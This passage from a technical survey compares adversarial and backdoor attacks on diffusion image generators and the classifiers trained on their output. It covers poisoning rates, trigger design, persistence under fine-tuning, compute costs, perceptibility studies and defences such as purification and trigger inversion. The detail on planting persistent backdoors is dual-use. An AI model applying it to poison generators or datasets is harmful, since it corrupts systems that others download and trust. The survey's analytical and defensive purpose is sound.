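A first test that would take little compute is to run the ten or so classifiers from the DiffAttack tests on the tampered tench model's pictures and on the clean model's pictures from the same starting noise. If ResNet-50 and ViT-B recognised the tench equally often in both sets, the attack would be specific to Inception-v3.

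### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The same approach could compare all the methods, using one generator, one surrogate and one set of starting noises. The clean generator turns each starting noise into an ordinary picture. An image-specific attack alters that picture, a steered sampler starts from the same noise and adds guidance, and a tampered generator runs on the same noise with altered weights. Every adversarial image then has a clean counterpart, even for attacks that need no photograph.

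The score can then exclude the target classifier's ordinary mistakes. Suppose the classifier labels 90 of 100 clean pictures correctly, and the attack makes it mislabel 45 of those 90. If people no longer recognise the subject in 9 of the 45, the transfer rate is 36/90, or 40%. Counting every wrong label would give 55/100, or 55%, because it would include those 9 pictures and the ten that the classifier already got wrong.

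The attacker's goal also has to be the same, since both AdvDiff and DiffAttack transfer very differently depending on whether they aim for a particular label. The amount of visible change has to match too. Each method has a strength setting, and the comparison should show transfer across a range of settings, so that an attack cannot rank higher simply by damaging the pictures more.

An attacker who alters photographs or steers a sampler can make several candidates, test them on a few local classifiers and send only one that fools them all. Someone who tampers with a generator can't select images this way, because the generator's users keep whatever it produces. A fair test would therefore report the success rate of single, unselected images for every method. For methods that let the attacker choose, it would also report the rate after a fixed number of attempts.

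## Does a backdoor persist across samplers, fine-tuning and training sets?

For an embedded method to transfer, the hidden behaviour has to fool other classifiers and also survive when people use the generator differently from how the attacker did. They may pick a faster sampler, fine-tune the model on their own pictures, or train a new classifier on its output.

### Why BadDiffusion depends on the sampler

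BadDiffusion works with samplers that add fresh noise at each step, but it fails on the faster ones many people prefer, such as DDIM, which add none. Chou, Chen and Ho, who also developed BadDiffusion, explained why in *VillanDiffusion* (2023).

A sampler that keeps adding noise also has to remove more of it. Over small steps, it subtracts about twice as much of the predicted noise as a deterministic sampler does. In the one-pixel example for BadDiffusion, the extra 0.48 in the noise prediction at step 500 makes the random sampler remove the right amount of trigger. A deterministic sampler removes only half of it. VillanDiffusion corrects this with one extra factor. For BadDiffusion's way of mixing in the trigger, the loss on poisoned examples becomes

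‖ε + [2/(1 + ζ)] · [√(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 + √αₜ)] · δ − ε_θ(x*ₜ, t)‖²

With ζ = 1, for random samplers, this is BadDiffusion's loss. With ζ = 0, for deterministic ones, the extra 0.48 becomes 0.96.

The attacker has to choose ζ before training, and the choice affects how well the backdoor works with a given sampler. As Chou and colleagues gradually removed the randomness from DDIM, their backdoor trained with ζ = 0 reproduced its target more accurately, while BadDiffusion's became less accurate. (One sentence in the paper reverses BadDiffusion's result, but the derivation and the appendix both support the version given here.) Still, ζ = 0 suits many samplers, because DDIM and the newer fast samplers all approximate the same deterministic path from noise to picture.

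In tests on CIFAR-10 with seven samplers in nine configurations, poisoning about 10% of the images was enough to implant the backdoor. On larger pictures of faces, the attack needed 20% poisoning and much longer training. Other kinds of model also needed more poisoning. A latent diffusion model, the type that includes Stable Diffusion, needed 70% for one pair of trigger and target. The backdoor worked in about 70% of attempts on NCSN, an older type of diffusion model that adds noise without fading the image.

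A trigger in the prompt doesn't automatically carry over to new prompts either. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with a LoRA and left the text encoder unchanged. The made-up word "mignneko" worked as a trigger both with descriptions of celebrity faces and with captions of Pokémon drawings. The word "anonymous" worked with the face descriptions but badly with the Pokémon captions, because adding it to those captions hardly changed the encoder's output vectors. The denoising network then can't distinguish a triggered prompt from an ordinary one, and tends to generate the target equally often for both.

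*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an independent benchmark that reruns nine backdoor attacks, was less favourable to VillanDiffusion. Three fast samplers reproduced VillanDiffusion's target notably less well, and the attack did consistently worse on NCSN than on an ordinary diffusion model. BadDiffusion also got much worse with DDIM, as the theory predicts. TrojDiff was hardly affected, but its attacker supplies a modified version of DDIM. A wrong choice of ζ or a weak backdoor could explain VillanDiffusion's drop. The attack's mean squared error was 0.03 at 10% poisoning, the rate in the benchmark's main tests, compared with about 0.00002 at 30%.

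### One trigger for many models

In *UIBDiffusion* (2025), Han, Zhao and colleagues replaced the grey square with a universal adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern of the kind DIFF2 uses. They trained a small network, guided by an image classifier, to produce the pattern, then planted the backdoor with VillanDiffusion's objective. On CIFAR-10, the pattern changed each pixel by at most 0.04, compared with 0.47 for the earlier triggers.

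The backdoor worked in 100% of attempts with each of eleven samplers. It also needed little poisoned data. With 2% of the training data poisoned, its output had a similarity (SSIM) of 0.96 to the target picture, compared with less than 0.02 for BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion. The comparison at 5% is less reliable. Han and colleagues report success rates of 100% for their attack and 56% for VillanDiffusion, but they also report an average similarity of 0.99 for VillanDiffusion, which is impossible if nearly half of its attempts failed.

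They call the trigger universal because it works on any image and any diffusion model, but an attacker must still train the backdoor into each model before the trigger works on it. The tests on CIFAR-10 and on faces also used different trigger patterns. A single poisoned copy may not work with all eleven samplers, because VillanDiffusion's objective has to be set for either random or deterministic sampling. The attacker can reuse the method across models instead of designing a new trigger for each one.

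Here the pattern only activates the backdoor, which makes the model generate a fixed picture of a hat or a cat. Unlike DIFF2's trigger, the pattern doesn't have to fool a classifier.

### Later changes to the model

People who download a generator often fine-tune it, add a LoRA, or merge it with another model by averaging the weights. BackdoorDM reports attack success rates before any such changes, so the rates don't measure whether a backdoor persists through them. They are still useful here because the attacks put the backdoor in different parts of Stable Diffusion, and changing one part may leave another untouched.

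RickRolling, for example, alters only the text encoder. In the benchmark, GPT-4o judged that 97% of triggered prompts for a dog produced a cat. This backdoor remains if a user adds a LoRA to the denoising network, but swapping in a clean text encoder removes it. EvilEdit writes the trigger into the cross-attention layers in about 17 seconds, and it succeeded on 61% of prompts. Switching to a new text encoder of the same kind would not remove this backdoor, but fine-tuning those layers might. VillanDiffusion's prompt backdoor is in a LoRA, so it disappears if the user removes the LoRA, but merging the LoRA into the weights makes the backdoor part of the model.

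Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't directly train the network to lose a triggered backdoor, because the loss covers only the user's own pictures, none of which contain the trigger. Any damage to the backdoor is a side effect. Lin and colleagues also found that some neurons in a model with BadDiffusion's backdoor respond much more strongly to triggered noise than to clean noise, mainly early in sampling. If the backdoor relies on neurons that clean pictures barely activate, fine-tuning on clean pictures would change those neurons' connections very little.

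Some indirect evidence comes from Elijah, a repair method that guesses the trigger and then fine-tunes the model to stop responding to it. Elijah guessed UIBDiffusion's trigger wrong, so the fine-tuning had nothing to do with the real one. Han and colleagues found that the backdoor still worked in 100% of attempts at every poisoning rate from 5% to 90%, even though FID shifted by as much as 15 points. In BackdoorDM, the same repair lowered the FID of another model with a faint trigger by 39 points without changing its error against the target, although that backdoor was weak to begin with. These results show that a model can change noticeably and keep its backdoor, but not how long a backdoor would last under extended training on new pictures.

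Trigger-free tampering is probably more fragile. CRAFTed-Diffusion moves the weights by a total distance of 0.05. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a common choice for fine-tuning, the first update would move them about six times as far. A long move in an unrelated direction could still leave the tampering in place. But fine-tuning the tampered tench model on real photographs of tench trains it on the pictures it has learned to distort, so the loss penalizes that distortion. Averaging the model equally with a clean copy would halve the change to 0.025, and the attack was already weak for most classes at 0.05.

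### From the generator's pictures into a new classifier

Developers who have too few photographs sometimes train classifiers partly on generated ones. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used this practice to pass a backdoor from a generator to a classifier. The attacker adds a faint pattern to the generator's training pictures of one class, such as golf balls, and leaves the labels correct. The generator then reproduces the pattern when asked for golf balls. A classifier trained on these pictures learns that the pattern indicates a golf ball, so the attacker can add the pattern to a picture of a church and get the label "golf ball".

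The generator needs only an ordinary prompt, not a trigger. Its pictures show golf balls and are labeled correctly, so they are not adversarial examples. The trigger works only on the classifier trained on them.

In the main tests, half of the classifier's training pictures were real and half were generated. The table shows results for two trigger patterns, SIG, which is a set of faint, evenly spaced stripes, and U-COMBAT, which is a more detailed pattern from a trained network. The success rate is the share of triggered test pictures that the classifier gave the attacker's label.

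| Generator and dataset | Pattern | Clean accuracy, clean generator | Clean accuracy, tampered generator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | SIG | 94.5% | 94.2% | 99.6% |
| Trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | U-COMBAT | 94.5% | 94.2% | 79.8% |
| Trained from scratch, ten ImageNet classes | SIG | 86.2% | 84.4% | 66.8% |
| Trained from scratch, ten ImageNet classes | U-COMBAT | 86.2% | 85.6% | 51.6% |
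| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, ten ImageNet classes | SIG | 86.5% | 84.8% | 63.7% |
| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, ten ImageNet classes | U-COMBAT | 86.5% | 85.2% | 46.5% |

Lu and colleagues stress that the tampered generator improves clean accuracy. It does so relative to using no generated pictures, which gave 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 82.4% on the ImageNet classes, but a clean generator improves accuracy slightly more. A developer without a clean generator for comparison would see only the improvement.

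Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion seems to work almost as well as training a generator from scratch, but the comparison isn't equal because Lu and colleagues made the trigger stronger when testing the fine-tuned generator, by a quarter for SIG and two and a half times for U-COMBAT.

Plain fine-tuning on pictures poisoned with the original COMBAT pattern, which differs from picture to picture, had a success rate of only 2.5%. This directly supports the earlier concern that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and denoising steps would erase faint perturbations in training data. Lu and colleagues raised the success rate to 46.5% by using one pattern for every picture, designed to survive blurring, adding penalties that keep clean and patterned pictures apart during training, and continuing to train on the other classes. Without the last change, the success rate fell to 0.2% because the pattern appeared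 in pictures of every class, including churches, so a classifier would not learn to link it specifically with golf balls.

The attack also worked when Lu and colleagues kept a pretrained CLIP network fixed and trained only a final layer on generated CIFAR-10 images. The success rate reached 60.3% with SIG and 64.5% with U-COMBAT.

### A trigger that appears by chance

Unlike BadDiffusion, *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) does not require inserting a trigger into the user's noise, because its trigger is so small that random noise sometimes resembles it. On German traffic signs, a 4 × 4 trigger set off the backdoor in about 15% of pictures made from clean noise, compared with about 1% for an 8 × 8 trigger.

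During training, the attacker mixes the trigger into the noisy picture only within a window of steps, for example from step 750 to step 250. At noisier steps, the network learns to make an ordinary picture. Inside the window, it learns to steer pictures of the chosen class towards a version with a small magenta square, and to ignore the trigger for all other classes. Windows early or in the middle of sampling worked, but a window over the last 500 steps mostly failed.

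The magenta square then becomes the classifier's trigger. Aiken and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on the generated pictures and tested them on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CALISA, their own set of Canadian and US signs. In the "same-class" version, the square appears on correctly labelled pictures of one class. In the "all-to-one" version, the generator sometimes responds to a request for that class with a picture of any class with the square on it, so some labels are wrong.

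| Dataset | Version | Clean accuracy, DDPM | Success rate, DDPM | Clean accuracy, DDIM | Success rate, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No backdoor | 84.1% | 11.6% | 85.5% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same-class | 83.1% | 96.5% | 82.3% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 82.8% | 95.0% | 80.8% | 69.4% |
| GTSRB | No backdoor | 98.2% | 3.9% | 98.8% | 2.7% |
| GTSRB | Same-class | 98.3% | 28.4% | 97.3% | 17.6% |
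| GTSRB | All-to-one | 97.6% | 98.5% | 96.6% | 79.0% |
| CALISA | No backdoor | 98.2% | 2.5% | 97.7% | 0.7% |
| CALISA | Same-class | 97.3% | 64.4% | 97.6% | 28.6% |
| CALISA | All-to-one | 97.5% | 86.9% | 97.7% | 96.5% |

DDPM here means the random sampler of Ho and colleagues. The paper's text mentions a 12% loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but these figures show a loss of one to five points.

In the same-class version on CIFAR-10 with the random sampler, it was enough for about 9% of the chosen class to have a square, or roughly 440 of the 50,000 training pictures. A bright square that always looks the same is easy for a classifier to learn and for a person to spot. Aiken and colleagues chose it because they could count it automatically, and they expect subtler marks to work too, but the results for Data-Chain Backdoor suggest that detailed patterns survive generation less well.

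The backdoor in the generator persisted across six samplers. In the same-class version on CIFAR-10, each sampler, starting from clean noise, produced the square in between 3% and 10% of the chosen class's images. The effect on classifiers varied more. The attack's success rate was 96.5% with DDPM but 49.2% with DDIM, although DDIM produced slightly more squares.

Aiken and colleagues also wanted the square to change the label of only one class, for instance from one particular traffic sign to another, but the classifiers also gave the attacker's label to triggered pictures of other classes.

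### What changes when the classifier learns the attack

An adversarial image exploits weaknesses a classifier already has, and the classifier still works normally on the next clean picture. A poisoned generator changes what a classifier learns when it trains on the generated pictures. The attacker can therefore use a trigger such as stripes or a magenta square, which doesn't depend on any classifier's existing weaknesses, and the poor transfer of adversarial images to other architectures matters much less. But the attacker has to wait for someone to train on the pictures, and be able to put the trigger into whatever the classifier sees later.

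Training on attacked images doesn't always plant a backdoor, and *Deceptive Diffusion* proposes such training as a defence. In Data-Chain Backdoor, the harm comes from a pattern that appears with only one label.

Someone who receives an adversarial image can discard it, but deleting a poisoned generator doesn't fix a classifier already trained on its pictures. A normal accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the problem, because the test pictures don't contain the trigger.

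## What does each family cost in computation and image quality?

Altering photographs or steering a sampler takes extra computation for every picture. Tampering with a generator's weights takes a lot of computation once, but afterwards a misclassified picture takes no longer to make than an ordinary one. Which approach takes less computation overall depends on how many pictures the attacker wants and how many of them fool the classifier.

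### Seconds per picture

Dai and colleagues, who developed AdvDiff, timed several attacks on ImageNet pictures. DiffAttack took 28.2 seconds per picture, AdvDiffuser 38.6 and AdvDiff 9.2. DiffAttack is slow because each of its 30 rounds passes a gradient back through five denoising steps. AdvDiff runs 200 denoising steps but never passes a gradient through the diffusion network. The older GAN attack took 10 to 11 seconds, longer than AdvDiff, even though Dai and colleagues list speed as a weakness of diffusion attacks compared with GANs. They don't name their hardware, and it is unclear whether AdvDiff's time covers one complete run or all five.

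If fine-tuning the generator takes 10 hours (36,000 seconds) and generating a picture takes 2 seconds, then producing n pictures takes 36,000 + 2n seconds with tampering and 28.2n seconds with DiffAttack. The two times are equal at about 1,400 pictures (36,000/26.2). The 10-hour and 2-second figures are assumptions, not measurements.

That calculation assumes that every picture from the tampered generator fools the classifier. In Beerens and Higham's tests, tampering lowered the classifier's accuracy by 25 percentage points on average, so the attack succeeded with only about one picture in four. At that rate, each success would take 8 seconds of generation instead of 2.

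| Attack compared with tampering | Time per picture | Break-even if every tampered picture succeeds | Break-even if one in four succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser | 38.6 s | 980 successes | 1,200 successes |
| DiffAttack | 28.2 s | 1,400 successes | 1,800 successes |
| AdvDiff | 9.2 s | 5,000 successes | 30,000 successes |

The comparison with AdvDiff also depends heavily on the class. Tampering lowered accuracy on tench by 87 points, so it would take less total time than AdvDiff after about 5,200 pictures. On French horns it lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so each success would take 100 seconds and tampering would never become faster overall. Each of Beerens and Higham's models attacks only one class, so an attacker who wanted ten classes would have to repeat the initial computation for each one.

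If other people run the tampered generator, they supply the 2 seconds of computation per picture. The attacker's computation stays at 10 hours, enough to make about 3,900 AdvDiff pictures, however many pictures those people generate.

### Faster attacks on single images

*TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports 12 seconds per picture, or 6.6 with early stopping, compared with 125 for ACA. ACA's time comes from its own paper, so the hardware may differ. Compared with TAIGen's 6.6 seconds per picture, tampering would save time only after about 7,800 pictures, even if every tampered picture worked.

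TAIGen inverts a given image, then perturbs the latent during only a few of the sampling steps that turn it back into an image. These steps are around the "mixing step", where noise begins to turn into a particular picture. Roy and colleagues locate the mixing step by a jump in the length of the latent. The published algorithm runs every sampling step, 100 in total on ImageNet. The 3 to 20 steps they describe the attack as needing are only those at which it changes the latent.

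Disturbing more steps makes the attack succeed more often but lowers image quality. On celebrity faces, TAIGen fooled the classifier on 37.8% of images when it changed one step, 77.8% with three steps and 99.6% with five. Roy and colleagues measured image quality with PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which higher is better. PSNR fell from 31.5 decibels with one step to 30.8 with three and 29.2 with five. Inverting and rebuilding the image without an attack already gave 32.2 decibels, a typical error of about 6 brightness levels out of 255. The five-step attack raised that error to about 9. Roy and colleagues report in the abstract that PSNR is above 30 on every dataset, but on faces this is true only with settings where the attack failed on at least a fifth of the images.

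TAIGen's success rates are hard to interpret. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate, it fooled GoogLeNet on 50% of ImageNet pictures, but VGG on 83% and SqueezeNet on 92%. Attacks normally work best on the classifier whose gradients they follow, so some of the errors may come from general damage to the picture. Testing the classifiers on pictures rebuilt without an attack would show how many.

Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, make the gradient itself cheaper. They write deterministic sampling in N steps as a sum of small updates:

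x₀ = x_N − (1/N) · [u(x_N) + u(x_{N−1}) + … + u(x₁)]

Here x_N is the starting noise, x₀ is the finished picture and u is the update that the network computes at each step. Changing x_N changes the first update directly and all the later ones indirectly. An exact gradient has to include every indirect effect, which made ACA run out of memory. Dou and colleagues treat the later updates as constants and differentiate only the first. If there were two steps and each removed a tenth of any change, the exact gradient would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while this shortcut would give 0.9 and ACA's cruder skip gradient would give 1.

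On an A100 graphics card, the shortcut computed one gradient in 1.6 seconds, while two memory-saving methods that compute the full gradient took 19 and 30 seconds. The shortcut also used about 35% less memory than the faster of these methods. Dou and colleagues then attacked 1,179 generated pictures that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly, adjusting the starting noise for 30 rounds. The shortcut succeeded on 96.3% of them, compared with about 52% for the full gradients, and changed the pictures less. They suspect that full gradients explode over long chains. However, they describe only one step size, so better tuning might have helped the full-gradient methods.

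If the 1.6 seconds also applied to this attack, its 30 rounds would take about 49 seconds, compared with more than nine minutes for the faster full-gradient method. That is still slower than DiffAttack, which passes through only five steps. The shortcut therefore helps most with attacks like ACA that start from almost pure noise. It can also speed up tampering. When Dou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's weights to raise a quality score, the shortcut took about half as long as an existing method. Halving the assumed 10 hours would halve every break-even figure in the table.

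### What the quality scores miss

The damage to an altered photograph depends mostly on how far the attacker inverted it. A picture made from noise has no original to compare it with, so Dai and colleagues compared whole sets of pictures. In this comparison, DiffAttack again altered pictures from the clean generator.

| Pictures | FID (lower is better) | sFID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) | Precision | Recall |
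|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean diffusion model | 12.3 | 25.4 | 385.5 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| AdvDiff | 16.2 | 30.4 | 343.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 22.8 | 33.4 | 220.8 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| DiffAttack | 20.5 | 40.2 | 264.3 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| AdvDiffuser | 26.8 | 38.6 | 206.8 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Clean BigGAN | 19.3 | 45.7 | 250.3 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| GAN attack using BigGAN | 25.4 | 52.1 | 129.4 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
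| Clean SAGAN | 41.9 | 50.2 | 26.7 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GAN attack using SAGAN | 52.8 | 52.2 | 12.5 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

AdvDiff has the best scores of any attack, but part of its lead over DiffAttack, which is untargeted, comes from having a different goal. The untargeted version of AdvDiff has a slightly worse FID than DiffAttack and slightly better precision, so the two seem to damage images by roughly the same amount when they have the same goal.

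FID and sFID, a variant that takes more account of layout, don't measure the quality of individual pictures. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found a better FID for AdvDiffuser (21.3) than for AdvDiff (34.3), although they considered nearly half of AdvDiffuser's pictures invalid.

The Inception Score is high when Inception-v3 labels each picture confidently and the set covers many labels. An attack that fools Inception-v3 can therefore lower the score without visibly damaging the images. Dai and colleagues noticed this, and their results are consistent with it. Untargeted AdvDiff fooled Inception-v3 nearly three times as often as the targeted version and had a much lower Inception Score.

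Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie close to some real picture in a network's feature space. That real picture doesn't have to show what the attacker asked for, so a perfect picture of a cat still counts as good when the attacker asked for a dog.

Recall is the share of real pictures that lie close to some generated one, so it measures variety. Dai and colleagues treat a rise in recall, as in the GAN attacks, as a sign that pictures have changed class. But if some dogs turn into cats and vice versa, the set as a whole may cover the same range of pictures as before. Scattered, low-quality pictures can also raise recall, because the method then draws a wider neighbourhood around each one. Recall also rose slightly for AdvDiff, so by Dai and colleagues' reasoning some of its pictures would have changed class too.

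When there is no original image, the attack's output can be compared with a clean image made from the same noise. Dai and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.03 for AdvDiff and 0.14 for its untargeted version. They also report an SSIM of 0.21 for AutoAttack, on a scale where identical images score 1. Such a low score is hard to believe for an attack that can change each pixel by at most 8 levels, so these measurements may be faulty.

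### Can people see the changes?

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether images had been modified. They tested three attacks that change colours (SemAdv, cAdv and NCF) and three that use diffusion models (DiffAttack, ACA and the 2023 probabilistic method of Zhang and colleagues, which they call AdvPP). The 346 participants first had to pass tests of colour vision and comprehension. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The study counted an attack as imperceptible only if its images scored within 0.2 of the real photographs on average.

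| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, attacked images | Mean rating, real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed by a wide margin. SemAdv, which only shifts an image's hue and saturation, did better than DiffAttack. ACA's fairly good result doesn't mean that it preserves the photograph, because participants never saw an image next to its original. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's images as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals.

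The test was demanding because the attacked ResNet-50 had been adversarially trained, so the attacks had to make larger changes than they would against an ordinary classifier. Participants also knew they were looking for edited images, and someone scrolling past a picture online would probably notice less.

Such a study costs about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues tried GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as a substitute, which cost less than $5. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to 89% of DiffAttack's images and 61% of ACA's, but only 29% of AdvPP's.

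They also report that automatic quality scores ranked the attacks in almost the opposite order to people. NCF, the easiest attack to notice, had the best Fréchet distance (147), and AdvPP had the worst (1,865). However, they scored only each attack's successful images, about 2,700 for NCF and 240 for AdvPP. Small samples inflate Fréchet distances, as they did with CRAFTed-Diffusion's FID. With one exception, the distances fall as the number of images rises, so sample size probably explains much of the ranking. DiffAttack and ACA are easier to compare because each had about 1,300 images. DiffAttack had the better Fréchet distance (696 against 793), but people gave ACA better ratings, so the automatic scores and people do seem to disagree somewhat even when sample sizes are similar.

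### Does the picture still show the right thing?

An adversarial image of a dog can still be valid if the edit is visible, because people may notice the edit and still see a dog. A natural-looking image that no longer shows a dog is a more serious problem, because the classifier's new label may then be correct.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example as any image that looks legitimate to people but that the classifier labels differently than they do. For each of two classifiers, they used a GAN to make 1,000 images of each handwritten digit that the classifier misclassified. Five people then labelled every image, choosing "N/A" if it didn't look like any digit, and the majority decided. The majority chose the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made for one classifier and 88.8% for the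 other, compared with 99.6% for ordinary MNIST digits. For the digit 1, the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%, so about half of the apparent successes on that digit were not adversarial examples.

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) had a much better result with GAN images of ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object. Three people labelled each of 4,800 adversarial images, and the majority label matched the intended one for 99.2% of them. The share was 99.7% for an attack that changed fine detail and 98.7% for one that changed the broader style, which made a few images unrecognisable. The result may be better partly because scenes are harder than digits to turn into another class. Song and colleagues were also attacking classifiers with proven resistance to small changes, which may have forced their attack to alter the digits more.

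The problem also affects tampered generators. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) fine-tuned GANs to produce adversarial images, an early form of trigger-free tampering. It counted an image as a success only if people saw the class the attacker had requested. Otherwise, a generator could score well by drawing the class the attacker wants the classifier to report instead of the requested one. Neither *Deceptive Diffusion* nor CRAFTed-Diffusion has a comparable test with human labels.

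Dai and colleagues argue that changed labels are mainly a problem for GANs. A GAN builds the picture from a short latent, so a small change to the latent can alter the whole subject, whereas AdvDiff makes many small changes during denoising. In the paper's digit study, people marked about 10% of AdvDiff's pictures and 43% of the GAN's as changed. This supports a difference but not the claim that AdvDiff "barely generates" such pictures. Correcting for changed labels would lower AdvDiff's success rate against a simple digit classifier from 94% to about 85%, and the GAN's from 89% to about 51%. Dai and colleagues attribute AdvDiff's visible flaws on digits partly to the tiny images. A labelling test on ImageNet could have checked this explanation.

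Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues want people to filter out invalid pictures, and they say such pictures explain why other attacks transferred better than VENOM. They are less worried about altered photographs, which looked almost identical to the originals in their tests. But they excluded untargeted AdvDiff from their comparison because they judged its pictures too degraded to be valid. Damaged pictures may therefore explain some of untargeted AdvDiff's good transfer in Dai and colleagues' tests.

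A labelling study would also have to include clean pictures, meaning those made without an attack. Before Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues removed ambiguous class names, ResNet-50 recognised only 40% of Stable Diffusion's clean pictures, and some of those pictures probably showed the wrong thing. If people judged that 10% of the clean pictures and 12% of the attacked ones didn't show what was requested, the attack would be responsible for only about two percentage points of the mismatch.

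## Which defences work against each family?

The owner of a classifier usually sees only finished images, and may not know whether an attacker altered a photograph, steered a sampler or published a tampered generator. Someone who downloads a generator can examine the model before using it. Most published defences suit one of these two situations, and almost all defences for generators assume the attacker planted a trigger.

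### Training the classifier on attacks

Adversarial training prepares a classifier by attacking it while it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ b

In adversarial training, PGD searches for the perturbation within a set bound that most increases the loss on each training image, and the classifier learns the correct label for the perturbed image. This training covers only changes that the search can reach. The bound is typically 8 of 255 brightness levels, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but DiffAttack changed a pixel by 0.84 in one example.

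Adversarial training seems to make diffusion-based attacks harder. DiffAttack succeeded on 45% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in SCOOTER, compared with 86% against an ordinary Inception-v3 in its original test, though the set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison. NCF, which only recolours the image, succeeded on 92% against the same ResNet-50, so robustness to small pixel changes doesn't carry over well to large colour changes.

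The training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In the DIFF2 tests, it raised ResNet-50's error rate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 11% to about 20%.

### Purifying the image first

DiffPure leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each image before classification by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. The DIFF2 tests used 75 of 1,000 noise steps, which on Ho and colleagues' schedule gives the image a weight of 0.97 and the noise a weight of 0.25. This noise randomly changes a typical pixel by about 32 brightness levels, enough to mask a pixel attack capped at 8 levels. The diffusion model is unlikely to restore the attack's pattern when it removes the noise.

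A smooth change is much harder to hide with noise. Suppose an attack darkens a 20-by-20-pixel patch of a dog's fur by 10 levels. Averaged over the patch's 400 pixels, the noise shrinks from 32 levels to 32/√400 = 1.6, so the darker patch remains clear in the noisy image. The diffusion model also keeps the patch because dark fur is natural on a dog. Attacks that have already passed through a diffusion model tend to consist of changes like this.

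Dai and colleagues tested several attacks on ResNet-50 behind DiffPure. The middle column gives their results without the purifier.

| Attack | ResNet-50 alone | ResNet-50 behind DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 22.2% |
| DiffAttack | – | 30.6% |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 41.6% |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 75.2% |

Some of these errors would have happened without an attack, because purification alters the picture. An attack rarely corrects a mistake, so the error rate without an attack is probably no higher than the 22.2% under AutoAttack. If so, the attack accounts for at least 19 percentage points of AdvDiff's error rate and at least 53 points of the untargeted version's rate.

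DiffAttack is also untargeted, so the two attacks are comparable, and AdvDiff beats it by 45 points. But part of that lead may come from damage to the images, since a purifier that removes adversarial noise can't restore a dog that the attack has turned into something else.

Attacks designed to account for the purifier have since lowered purification's measured robustness. The purifier is also another downloaded model, which DIFF2 makes part of the attack.

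Nobody seems to have tested either defence on images from Deceptive Diffusion or CRAFTed-Diffusion. Deceptive Diffusion's digits carry an imitation of PGD noise, so purification would probably remove much of it. Purification's effect on CRAFTed-Diffusion images is harder to predict, because the attack mainly changes fine detail, which a purifier redraws, but that detail itself came from a diffusion model. Neither defence helps against a backdoor that makes the generator draw a cat when someone asks for a dog, because the classifier labels the cat correctly.

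### Guessing the trigger

A person who has the generator can search it for a backdoor. One method, trigger inversion, tries to work out the trigger from the model's behaviour without knowing the target picture. A backdoored network has to remove the trigger during sampling, so its noise predictions contain part of the trigger, which the method uses.

For BadDiffusion, that part is the fraction √(1 − ᾱₜ)/(1 + √αₜ) from its training loss, which is about 0.5 at the noisiest step. Elijah, the earliest of these methods, uses only that step. It adds a candidate trigger δ to random noise and adjusts δ until the network's prediction shifts by half of δ. Suppose the true trigger is 1.0 at some pixel and the noise there is 0.5. The pixel starts at 1.5, and the backdoored network predicts 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.0. A clean network would predict that nearly all of the input is noise, about 1.5, so its prediction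 would shift by the whole δ. That shift can equal half of δ only if δ is zero. This fits an observation from TERD, a later method, that the search ends near zero on clean models.

TERD starts from two different noise samples and looks for a trigger that makes the denoising results agree. It then uses the images this trigger produces to refine its estimate of the trigger.

Truong and Le combine both ideas in PureDiffusion and apply them to the first 50 denoising steps. The first stage minimises

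‖ε_θ(x*ₜ, t) − λₜ · δ‖²

averaged over noise samples and steps, where λₜ is the fraction of the trigger that the network should predict at step t. The second stage compares two runs with the same candidate trigger and different noise. It subtracts the known noise from each prediction and adjusts δ until the remainders match. In an ablation, the first stage alone gave triggers that set off the backdoor in 93% of attempts but looked little like the real ones. The second stage alone gave closer copies that worked in only 73%. Using both kept the 93% and the closer likeness.

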